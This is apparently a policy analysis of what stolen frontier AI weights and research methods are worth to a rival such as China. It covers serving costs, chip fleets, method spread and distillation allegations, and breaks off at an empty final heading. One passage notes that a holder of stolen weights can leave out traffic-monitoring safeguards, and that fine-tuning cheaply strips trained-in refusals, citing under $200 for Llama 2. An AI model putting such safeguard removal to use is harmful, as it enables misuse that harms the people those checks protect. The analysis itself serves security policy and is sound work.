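Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and several companies described how they got it running. K3 is a good stand-in for a stolen frontier model. It was "very near the frontier at release", according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to Chinese models.

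A weights file is useless without a program that applies its numbers in the right order. The program runs a long calculation for every token it writes, a token being a piece of text about as long as a short word. Kimi K3 needed a lot of new code because about three quarters of its layers keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of a record of every token. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026) reports that supporting the model required redesigning how vLLM, a popular free program for running models, stores and reuses earlier work.

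The thief then has to check that the model works as well as it did for its owner. *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, by Baseten, an American company that runs models for customers, attributes most quality problems to the code that prepares the model's input and interprets its output. A small mistake in this code may leave the model able to chat but unreliable at using other software. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, offers companies a program that catches such mistakes. Without such a program, a thief would have to compare the stolen model's answers with the original's, which is possible only if the owner lets people use the original.

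The engineers also have to divide the model among many chips and write fast routines for the type of chip they have. A Chinese thief might have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, whose software is much less mature than Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. Tests on AMD chips suggest how much software could matter. AMD's MI355X has as much memory as Nvidia's B300 and reads it as quickly. But when both chips ran K3 at the same speed for each user, the AMD chip processed only 27% as many tokens, according to figures in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*. Stealing the owner's software would not always help, because it may be written for different chips. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which design some of their own chips.

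To serve many users, the thief has to process their requests together and avoid reprocessing text the system has already handled. Baseten says the main challenge at large scale is sending each request to a machine that still holds the relevant earlier work.

All this can be very quick if someone else has already written the code. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a company with no special access to Moonshot served K3 on the day its weights came out, because two free programs already supported it. The teams behind those programs had seen the model early. Free programs would not already support a stolen private model, so the thief would have to steal the code to run it or write that code themselves.

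### How many chips one copy needs

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot compressed most of them to half a byte each during training, so the file takes up about 1.56 terabytes and fits on 12 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, it would take up 2.8 terabytes and need 20 H200s. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing. In practice, K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300s, and needs at least 16 of the older B200s.

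Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000, so the chips for the smallest setup cost about $320,000. A criminal group could afford that, though it might struggle to get the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot recommends serving K3 on 64 or more chips, because larger systems make better use of each one.

Chips can use one set of weights in memory for many tasks at once. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but the chips must read about 50 gigabytes from memory to produce that token. If several tasks need the same weights, the chips can read them once for all of those tasks. Each task has its own instructions and record of the work so far, so it counts as a separate running copy of the model.

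The number of copies per chip depends on how well engineers tune the system and how fast each copy has to run. Lambda, an American cloud company, ran 32 requests at once on 16 B200 chips, or two per chip, at about nine tokens a second each. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T*, a system of newer GB300 chips ran about 48 coding sessions at once, at 107 tokens a second each. K3 needs at least eight GB300s, so each chip handled at most six sessions.

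These results range from two slow copies per chip to six fast ones. The table shows what larger numbers of copies would require if every chip cost $40,000.

| Copies working at once | Chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $320,000 |
| 1,000 | 170 to 500 | $7 million to $20 million |
| 100,000 | 17,000 to 50,000 | $700 million to $2 billion |
| 10 million | 1.7 million to 5 million | $70 billion to $200 billion |

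A government could easily afford the first three rows. The last row would cost more than training any current model, and China could not buy that many advanced chips at any price while export controls last.

### Heim's argument about total compute

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Lennart Heim forecast that the United States could field about ten times as many AI workers as China. He compared chips to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make the same product as a company with ten, but it can't make as many units or try as many new designs. The commentary's shares of compute, 77% for the United States and 12% for China, imply a ratio closer to six than to ten.

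Heim's argument applies directly to theft, though Heim was not writing about it. Regular thefts of weights could keep a rival within months of the leader, but they would not change the ratio of copies the two can run.

Elly Rostoum made a similar case for the Washington think tank CEPA in August 2026, after the release of K3. Rostoum argued that with American and Chinese models near parity, whoever has the most compute will very likely win. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, some Chinese commentators who support buying American chips also argue that the shortage limits how quickly and widely Chinese companies can deploy AI.

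### China's chips at the end of 2026

Epoch AI measures fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic. The table combines its estimates with sales figures from the market research firm IDC.

| Source of China's chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production through 2025 | About 1.1 million |
| Smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 (likely range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
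| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's sales in China in the first half of 2026 | 110,000 to 680,000 |

The first row follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the AI compute sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the worldwide total at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

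The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and combines two estimates, one based on chips missing from legal supply chains and the other on sales in China's gray market. Known allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest is a guess at undetected smuggling. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $600 million of exports. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips.

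The range in the last row is wide because Nvidia sells several kinds of chip in China. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). They would equal about 680,000 H100s if all were H200s, but about 110,000 if all were H20s, the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with export controls.

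The H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy until the United States decided to allow sales of the H200. The H200 is about six times as powerful, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The American rule caps sales at the equivalent of about 900,000 H200s, as *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* notes. But conflicting American and Chinese rules then held up shipments at customs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

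The four rows add up to about three million H100-equivalents. The total leaves out smuggled chips and most foreign purchases since mid-2026, and includes some Huawei chips that are not yet in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. All of China had about 1.8 million at the time.

IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, which would be 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship another 23 million in 2026. If three quarters of those also go to the United States, the country will have about 32 million, not counting chips added by Google and Amazon in 2026. That is nearly 11 times as many as China, so Heim's figure of ten fits better now than when he wrote it. If China imported the full 900,000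 H200s on top of everything in the table, the ratio would fall to about eight.

### How many stolen copies China could run

A B200 or GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s, so two to six copies per chip works out to about 0.8 to 2.4 copies per H100-equivalent. At that rate, China's entire fleet could run between 2.4 million and 7 million copies of a model like K3, and the American fleet could run 26 million to 77 million.

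The Chinese figure is probably too high, because most of China's chips are older or less suited to such large models. SemiAnalysis measured 70 tokens a second per chip on H200s and 11,814 on GB300s. That greatly exaggerates the difference between the chips, since the H200s were handling only about one session at a time, but a real gap would remain after tuning. The H20 is an exception because, although it does far less arithmetic than an H100, it has more memory and reads it faster, so its H100-equivalent figure understates how well it runs models.

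Memory is also the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Generating an answer requires high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, because the chip must read the weights repeatedly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei therefore expects to build half of its 2026 chips with slower memory. Those chips suit processing a user's input, which takes more arithmetic but less memory traffic, so a thief could use them for that and generate the answers on better chips.

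China also needs its chips for other work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* roughly estimates that surveillance, recommendation systems, military-related AI and unidentified uses take up about 32% of the country's computing power. Companies need much of the rest for research and paying customers. If the government took a tenth of the chips to run a stolen model, it could run 240,000 to 700,000 copies.

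Chinese companies also rent computing power from American cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a range that shows how little anyone outside the providers knows. It would be unwise to run stolen American weights on American servers, but Chinese companies could move ordinary work to rented servers abroad, which would free chips at home for a stolen model.

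### Uses that need few copies

Hundreds of thousands of copies are more than enough for some purposes. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, warns that stolen models could help Chinese hackers write malware and find software flaws that nobody has yet fixed.

Suppose a government wanted to search 10,000 important programs for flaws, and the model wrote ten million tokens about each. At Lambda's modest rate, about 2,100 B200s could write those 100 billion tokens in a month. That many B200s have the computing power of about 5,200 H100s, or less than 0.2% of China's fleet. At Moonshot's public price of $15 per million output tokens, the work would cost $1.5 million.

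The leader would have a head start and could run far more copies of its own model to search the same programs for flaws. But defenders have to find the flaws, fix them and persuade everyone to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore be nearly as dangerous at hacking as one with the same amount. Advising a general staff or helping a small team design a weapon would take even fewer copies than hacking.

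Someone who holds the weights can also use a model more freely than a paying customer. Some safeguards are separate programs that monitor the model's traffic, and a thief can leave them out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that in its comparison of coding models, 13 of 80 tasks triggered a fallback in Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking stopped GPT-5.6 Sol on ten. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are harder to avoid but cheap to remove. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights for less than $200. Even if doing the same to a frontier model cost a hundred times as much, it would cost less than $20,000.

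Each extra copy also adds less value as the number of copies grows. A government would give its first copies to the most valuable work, so a country with a tenth as many copies may get more than a tenth of the benefit. If the benefit grew with the square root of the number of copies, a tenth of the copies would give about 32% of the benefit. Nobody has measured the real relationship for a whole economy. Heim's argument is strongest for work that every office and factory needs, where each extra copy adds about as much as the one before.

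### Whether the thief can make copies cheaper

A thief that is short of chips could use the stolen model to train smaller ones. The Cipher Brief piece argues that Chinese developers could get around export controls this way, and notes that DeepSeek has already moved reasoning skills from its R1 model into smaller models. A thief with the weights can ask the model as many questions as it likes and record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, and the owner cannot cut off access.

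The computing required is manageable. To write a trillion tokens of training text in a month at Lambda's rate, a thief would need about 21,000 B200s, or less than 2% of China's fleet. Better tuning could cut that number considerably. Suppose the smaller model uses ten billion weights per token. Training it on that text takes about six operations per weight per token, or 6 × 10²² in total, which 1,700 H100s could do in about a day.

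The smaller model would use about a tenth as many weights per token as K3, so the thief could run roughly ten times as many copies. The thief might then match the leader's number of copies, but each would be weaker than the original, especially on long and unfamiliar tasks. The leader can also distil its own model, and would then again have about ten times as many copies as the thief.

Better software has a similar effect. *WavePP* (Sharma, 2026) made the first stage of running a model, reading the input, two to three times faster on the same chips in a favorable case where many requests shared most of their text. The vLLM team made K3 generate text 3.1 times faster for a single user, from 118 to 370 tokens a second, by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and K3 check them together. Both methods are public, so both a thief and the victim could use them.

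Newer chips cut costs mainly for the country that can buy them. Running K3, a GB300 processes about twice as many tokens a second as a B200, at a third less cost per token. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will probably remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Falling costs therefore help the thief run any fixed number of copies, but they don't help it catch up with the number the leader can run.

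A thief might also try to improve the stolen model through further training. Small changes, such as teaching it military vocabulary or a company's internal procedures, would be easy, but building the next generation would be much harder. If effective compute grows 15x a year, as estimated earlier, the stolen model contains only about 7% of the effective compute that the leader's model will have a year later, and the thief would have to supply the other 93%.

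### What people did with leaked and open weights

Several developers have lost control of their weights or given them away, and these cases help test what weights are worth without equal computing power. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files online. Anyone could then download the largest model for free, though Meta had used roughly a million chip-hours to train it.

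People put it to use quickly. Within weeks a programmer had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford turned the smallest into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600, and another university group soon followed with Vicuna. Hobbyists shared versions without the usual refusals. Later Llama models, which Meta released openly, spread even further. Researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted one with 13 billion weights to gather and process intelligence, according to reports in 2024.

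No model built on the original LLaMA matched GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than two weeks after the LLaMA weights leaked. Meta came close only in July 2024, with a model trained with about 70 times as much compute as the largest original LLaMA. People who downloaded the leaked weights could adapt them but could not pay for training on that scale.

LLaMA is a weak test of what a theft could do, however, because it was behind the frontier when it leaked. K3 is a better test. Moonshot reported that K3 scored 88.3% on a test of command-line work, level with the best American models, although it trailed them on research-level physics. Companies with enough chips could offer a nearly frontier model to their customers the same day without having trained anything, and in that sense they closed the gap at once.

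Free weights did not make K3 cheap to use, though. According to the study of financial markets, Moonshot did not price it as a discount alternative, unlike DeepSeek's R1. No company is known to have used the weights to overtake the American leaders. Even Moonshot's successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was well behind them in December.

Developers near the frontier have generally borrowed methods from others but trained their own weights. Moonshot's K3, for example, combines the company's own designs with a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek published and another from Nvidia. A well-funded developer gains little from continuing to train a rival's old model when it can build a better one from scratch.

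Open releases are an imperfect guide to the effects of theft for two reasons. Most of the people who downloaded these models had far less compute than the Chinese state, so their failure to reach the frontier is weak evidence of what China could do with a stolen model. An open release also reaches everyone, including the leader, who can study the model and copy anything useful, whereas only the thief would gain from a secret theft. The thief could use the model for hacking or intelligence for months before the victim knew to defend itself.

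## What stolen research methods are worth

A stolen method can improve every model the thief goes on to build, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call a "generative advantage". Stolen weights are useful immediately, but newer models soon overtake them. The researchers therefore argue that some methods are more valuable than any single model, provided the thief has the compute, data and engineers to apply them. A thief without these might still sell the method to someone who has them.

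Techniques for improving a finished model often need little enough compute for a small team to use, and the team can apply them to a model that anyone may download. Techniques for running models efficiently ease the chip shortage that limits a thief with stolen weights. If a stolen technique let each chip run twice as many copies of a model, the thief would gain as much as if it had doubled its stock of chips.

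### How widely a method applies and how long it lasts

The value of a method depends partly on its transferability, or how easily it works with other models, chips and tasks. It also depends on its shelf life, or how long it gives its owner an advantage before something better replaces it or rivals discover it themselves.

The transformer is the network design behind most current language models. Its central idea, attention, lets the network weigh all the earlier words directly when it predicts the next one, instead of relying on a running summary of them. An engineer can explain this in minutes, and developers have also used it for images and proteins. Developers still build on the design nine years after Google researchers published it in 2017, but its publication left rivals no reason to steal it.

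A company's complete training process can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the company may have changed it by the time a thief has adapted it. A short note explaining why the company made its latest changes might be more useful than all the code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. A rival that stole this method before its publication in 2017 would not have gained a model, but it could have made every language model it built later better at following instructions. It might have had to wait years for the benefit, though. Epoch AI thinks the method would probably have been wasted on models as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

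### Aschenbrenner's claim that methods matter more than chips

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for guarding research methods in *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the race to build AI as capable as human experts. He wrote that the breakthroughs then under way would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster" in a few years and were much more important than export controls on chips.

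Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, with further gains from techniques that make models more useful. Several years of unpublished work could therefore be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He also expected developers to run out of good training text. A rival without the methods for getting past this "data wall" would be stuck however many chips it had.

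This is why he wanted companies to protect methods years before weights. Researchers were already developing the methods that would lead to very powerful AI, whereas the weights of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, would not help China much. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but predicted they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

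Aschenbrenner was right that an important new method was coming. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10x more training compute. By that estimate, this one method was worth roughly as much as his smaller figure, at least on those tests.

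The advantage did not last long. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published an account of how it had trained the model. The breakthrough had reached China well within 24 months, without any publicly known theft.

The broader claim looks too strong for the end of 2026. If a Chinese company's methods are eight months old and methods improve 3x a year, the company needs about twice the leader's compute to get the same result. At 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess, it needs 4.6 times as much. Methods would have to improve about 32x a year for an eight-month gap to be worth a tenfold larger cluster. Aschenbrenner also thought China might build larger clusters than the United States, in which case methods would have been the main thing it lacked. So far it has not, and the United States has roughly 11 times as much compute.

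Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets did leak. His forecast of a years-long lead assumed that companies would protect their secrets, and he quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's guess that China was downloading American labs' research every night. Nobody can rule out undetected theft on that scale, but rivals can also get methods in ordinary ways that security against spies would not stop.

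### How methods spread without theft

Companies learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and work out how a competitor built its product. A stolen method is worth only the time it saves over these routes, and that time can be short.

Epoch AI describes how academics imitated AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They knew its general design but not its exact structure or the details of its training. Within seven months they had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed only about half as much training compute. DeepMind published the missing details in July 2021, on the same day the academics published their work. Someone who had stolen those details at the start could have saved several months and perhaps gained the last ten percentage points,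 but the stolen details would have lost their value once DeepMind published them.

Reasoning models also spread within months, and some of o1's imitators used several times less training compute. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, its competitors knew it was worth pursuing, much as Soviet leaders knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was.

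An early theft could have saved much more time. Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a Redwood Research post, that OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months before releasing it. R1 came out about four months after o1. If a spy had stolen the method in November 2023 and the thief's engineers had also needed four months to use it, they would have had a reasoning model in March 2024, ten months before R1. With the same four months of work, a theft on the day OpenAI released o1 would have saved them nothing. The November theft might have saved less than ten months, because OpenAI was probably still developing the method then.

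A developer that learns a competitor's method still has to test what works with its own data and chips and then train a new model, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu have spent heavily on experiments, and Epoch AI concludes from this that borrowed ideas have not replaced the companies' own research.

The leader also copies its rivals. American researchers read DeepSeek's papers and can try its methods on far more chips, and researchers move both ways between smaller and larger companies. If both sides learn equally from each other, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Theft favors the follower more than this exchange does, because the thief learns the leader's methods without revealing its own.

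### Why some methods save more in larger training runs

Some methods work best in very large training runs, so a thief with fewer chips may save less than the earlier calculation assumed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, changed one feature at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than 2x. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7x, but all the changes together, including the switch to transformers, saved 7.9x. A thief who finds a company's list of improvements therefore cannot expect to get the full product of the listed savings.

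They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, in training runs of different sizes. They describe the saving as a function f(C). If the old design needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). f(C) is constant for a method that helps equally at every scale, but for the switch from LSTMs to transformers it grew as the runs got larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level they use for 2023, and estimate that the methods they studied produced a total compute saving of 3,360x. At 10¹⁶ operations, the saving was only about 20x. Most of the difference came from transformers. A further 3.7x came from the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which showed developers that they should increase training data as fast as model size.

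Between those two scales, the saving grew by an average of about 2.3x for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a leader discovers a method that behaves the same way and cuts its compute needs by 10x. A rival with a tenth of the training compute that stole the method would cut its needs by only about 4.3x. The theft would help the rival considerably but leave it further behind the leader than before the discovery.

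*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version as a formula, in which A is the quality of a developer's methods, T is its training compute and C is the capability of its model:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose a rival's methods (A) and compute (T) are both 10. Its capability is the smaller of A and T multiplied by T, or 10 × 10 = 100. If it steals methods with A = 100, the smaller value is still 10, so it gains nothing. If it later doubles its compute, its capability rises to 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 10 × 20 = 200 without the theft. Under this formula, stolen methods would be useful only to a rival about to get more chips.

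Real methods are unlikely to be this extreme, and the evidence for scale dependence has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than frontier models have. Epoch AI points out that the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that the effect might change over that range. The team also did not test better data or the training that follows the initial run. Epoch AI thinks data is the better explanation for why models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little.

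If much of the progress comes from data, a thief with few chips is in a better position. In Patel and Han's experiments, the gains from data and from model design were mostly independent, so a thief who learned only how a company prepares its data could get most of the gains from data without knowing the company's model design. But these experiments were small too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that developers found methods that suit large runs because they were looking for them, since companies were increasing their compute throughout the period. If so, a company with fewer chips might do better to look for methods that suit its own scale, which the leader's files are less likely to contain.

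### What a thief can learn from failed experiments

Theft can also be more valuable because methods can perform differently at large scale. Some look unimpressive in small tests but work very well in large ones. Many others, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A rival short of chips cannot run enough large tests to find out which methods work at scale, but it could learn this from the leader's records.

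Those records would also save the rival compute. Suppose it spends 70% of its compute on experiments and 30% on training its main model. If the stolen results let it halve its experiments and use the saved compute for training, training's share would rise to 65%, giving the main model about 2.2 times as much compute. At the earlier growth rates, that is worth a little over three months. This would add to any benefit from the methods themselves, but it would last only while the records were still relevant to the models the rival wanted to build.

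Papers and gossip are a poor substitute for stolen experiment records, because researchers seldom publish long lists of failures. Even an employee who changes jobs probably won't remember the exact results of hundreds of experiments.

### Whether greater secrecy has made theft more valuable

The longer a method would take to reach a rival by ordinary routes, the more the rival gains by stealing it. At the growth rates in the earlier calculation, each extra month of delay adds about 12 days to the time the rival saves by stealing all the leader's methods, or about 18 days if methods improve 10x a year.

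Companies seem to be publishing less of their best work. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examines papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, possibly because companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an edge. Leading developers are especially secretive about their training data and training compute, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

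Rivals also have to wait to study models that developers keep in house. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a company has good reason not to sell competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. Shlegeris thinks competition has recently shortened these delays for most models.

Even so, several signs suggest that methods spread quickly. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that many people on social media called it a cheaper alternative. Z.ai could not have copied and trained a model in a week, so if the two models were similar, it must already have had comparable methods. However, social media posts are weak evidence that they were similar, and careful tests have usually put Chinese models months behind.

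Shlegeris estimates that working inside a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is a guess about safety-relevant information, so it only roughly indicates how much stolen methods are worth. Shlegeris also thinks the companies have few important technical secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data, though distillation may partly explain how close they are.

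Companies do not always know what their rivals know. Shlegeris heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the training method behind o1. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, so neither company would have learned anything new by stealing them from DeepMind.

Researchers who change jobs probably shorten the useful life of stolen methods the most. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of researchers and engineers has grown about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At those rates, at least half of these employees at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic joined within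 the past year. Many would have brought experience from elsewhere, and each might leave with what they learn.

Aschenbrenner's counterexample is quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could reveal the essentials in an hour's conversation. But these firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months. Several leading AI companies are in California, where courts generally do not enforce noncompete agreements.

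Most of this movement is between American companies, so methods reach Chinese companies more slowly by ordinary routes. Suppose a method takes 2.5 months to reach a well-connected American competitor and eight months to reach a Chinese one. Stealing every method at once would save the American company about one month and the Chinese company about three. A Chinese company therefore has more to gain from theft than an American one, even if both have equally good engineers.

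At the end of 2026, Chinese models were still about as far behind as they had been on average from 2023 to 2025. They should have fallen much further behind if secrecy had greatly lengthened the shelf life of research methods. Any small increase in the gap could just as easily come from the growing difference in compute. Secrecy has probably protected data preparation and the details of training, which are hard to infer from a finished product, better than ideas such as reasoning, which anyone can see in use.

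Research secrets could still come to stay secret for longer. Shlegeris expects that if one company pulls clearly ahead, it will feel less pressure to release its models, and gossip about its research will dry up. Competitors would then have no released model to imitate, as they did with o1, and theft might be the only quick way to learn what the leader had found.

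## What copying models through their answers shows

Nobody has shown that a rival stole a frontier model's weights, but rivals have copied frontier models on a large scale by training on their answers. This practice, called distillation, provides the best available evidence of how far copying closes a gap in AI. It probably saves Chinese developers a few months, though the evidence is patchy and they still have to build most of each model themselves.

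### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distill a stronger model first picks a skill, such as fixing faulty code, and collects problems that test it. It sends the problems to the stronger model, called the teacher, and throws out the bad answers. It then trains its own model, called the student, to predict the good answers word by word.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of this copying. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

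According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), developers also use teachers to write text for the first stage of training, clean existing data and grade the student's attempts at problems. Grading with a strong teacher is most useful on long tasks, because the results are harder to check. For example, it takes a capable model to judge whether a student has converted a large program to another language without breaking it.

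Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probability that a teacher model gave to every possible next word, which contains much more information than the single word the teacher chose. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers cannot do this with private models because developers do not reveal those probabilities. Many American developers also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, partly to make distillation harder.

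### How distillation differs from theft

A rival that distills a model gets only training data, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets a finished model. The rival needs a good model of its own to train on that data, and the resulting model will resemble the original mainly in the skills the rival asked about. But the rival's engineers will know how to improve the model because they built it, while a thief may not know how to improve a stolen one.

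Breaking into a company's servers to copy its weights is a crime in the United States, but distillation in itself is legal and common. Developers distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells customers tools for doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, but a customer who ignores the restriction has normally broken a contract rather than a criminal law.

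Whether large collections of answers count as trade secrets is a new legal question, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. If people used fraudulent accounts, prosecutors might find it easier to charge them with unauthorized access. In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, CEPA reports.

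In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such copying and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to its export blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

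### What American companies and officials allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In June Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had collected Claude's answers through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

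The token estimates below use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert did not apply it to Alibaba, so that row is an extrapolation.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

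OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own models. These figures cover only what the companies detected and disclosed, so the real totals could be much higher.

In a memo on 23 April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. But he warned in the memo that they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, reports ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

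In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

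DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly replied to Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Associated Press (2026) asked DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai about the September advisory and received no immediate answer.

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the United States had no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

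That last argument is weak as a general defense, because a student can learn from a teacher's earlier versions. A developer can also switch teachers quickly. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

### What the allegations do not prove

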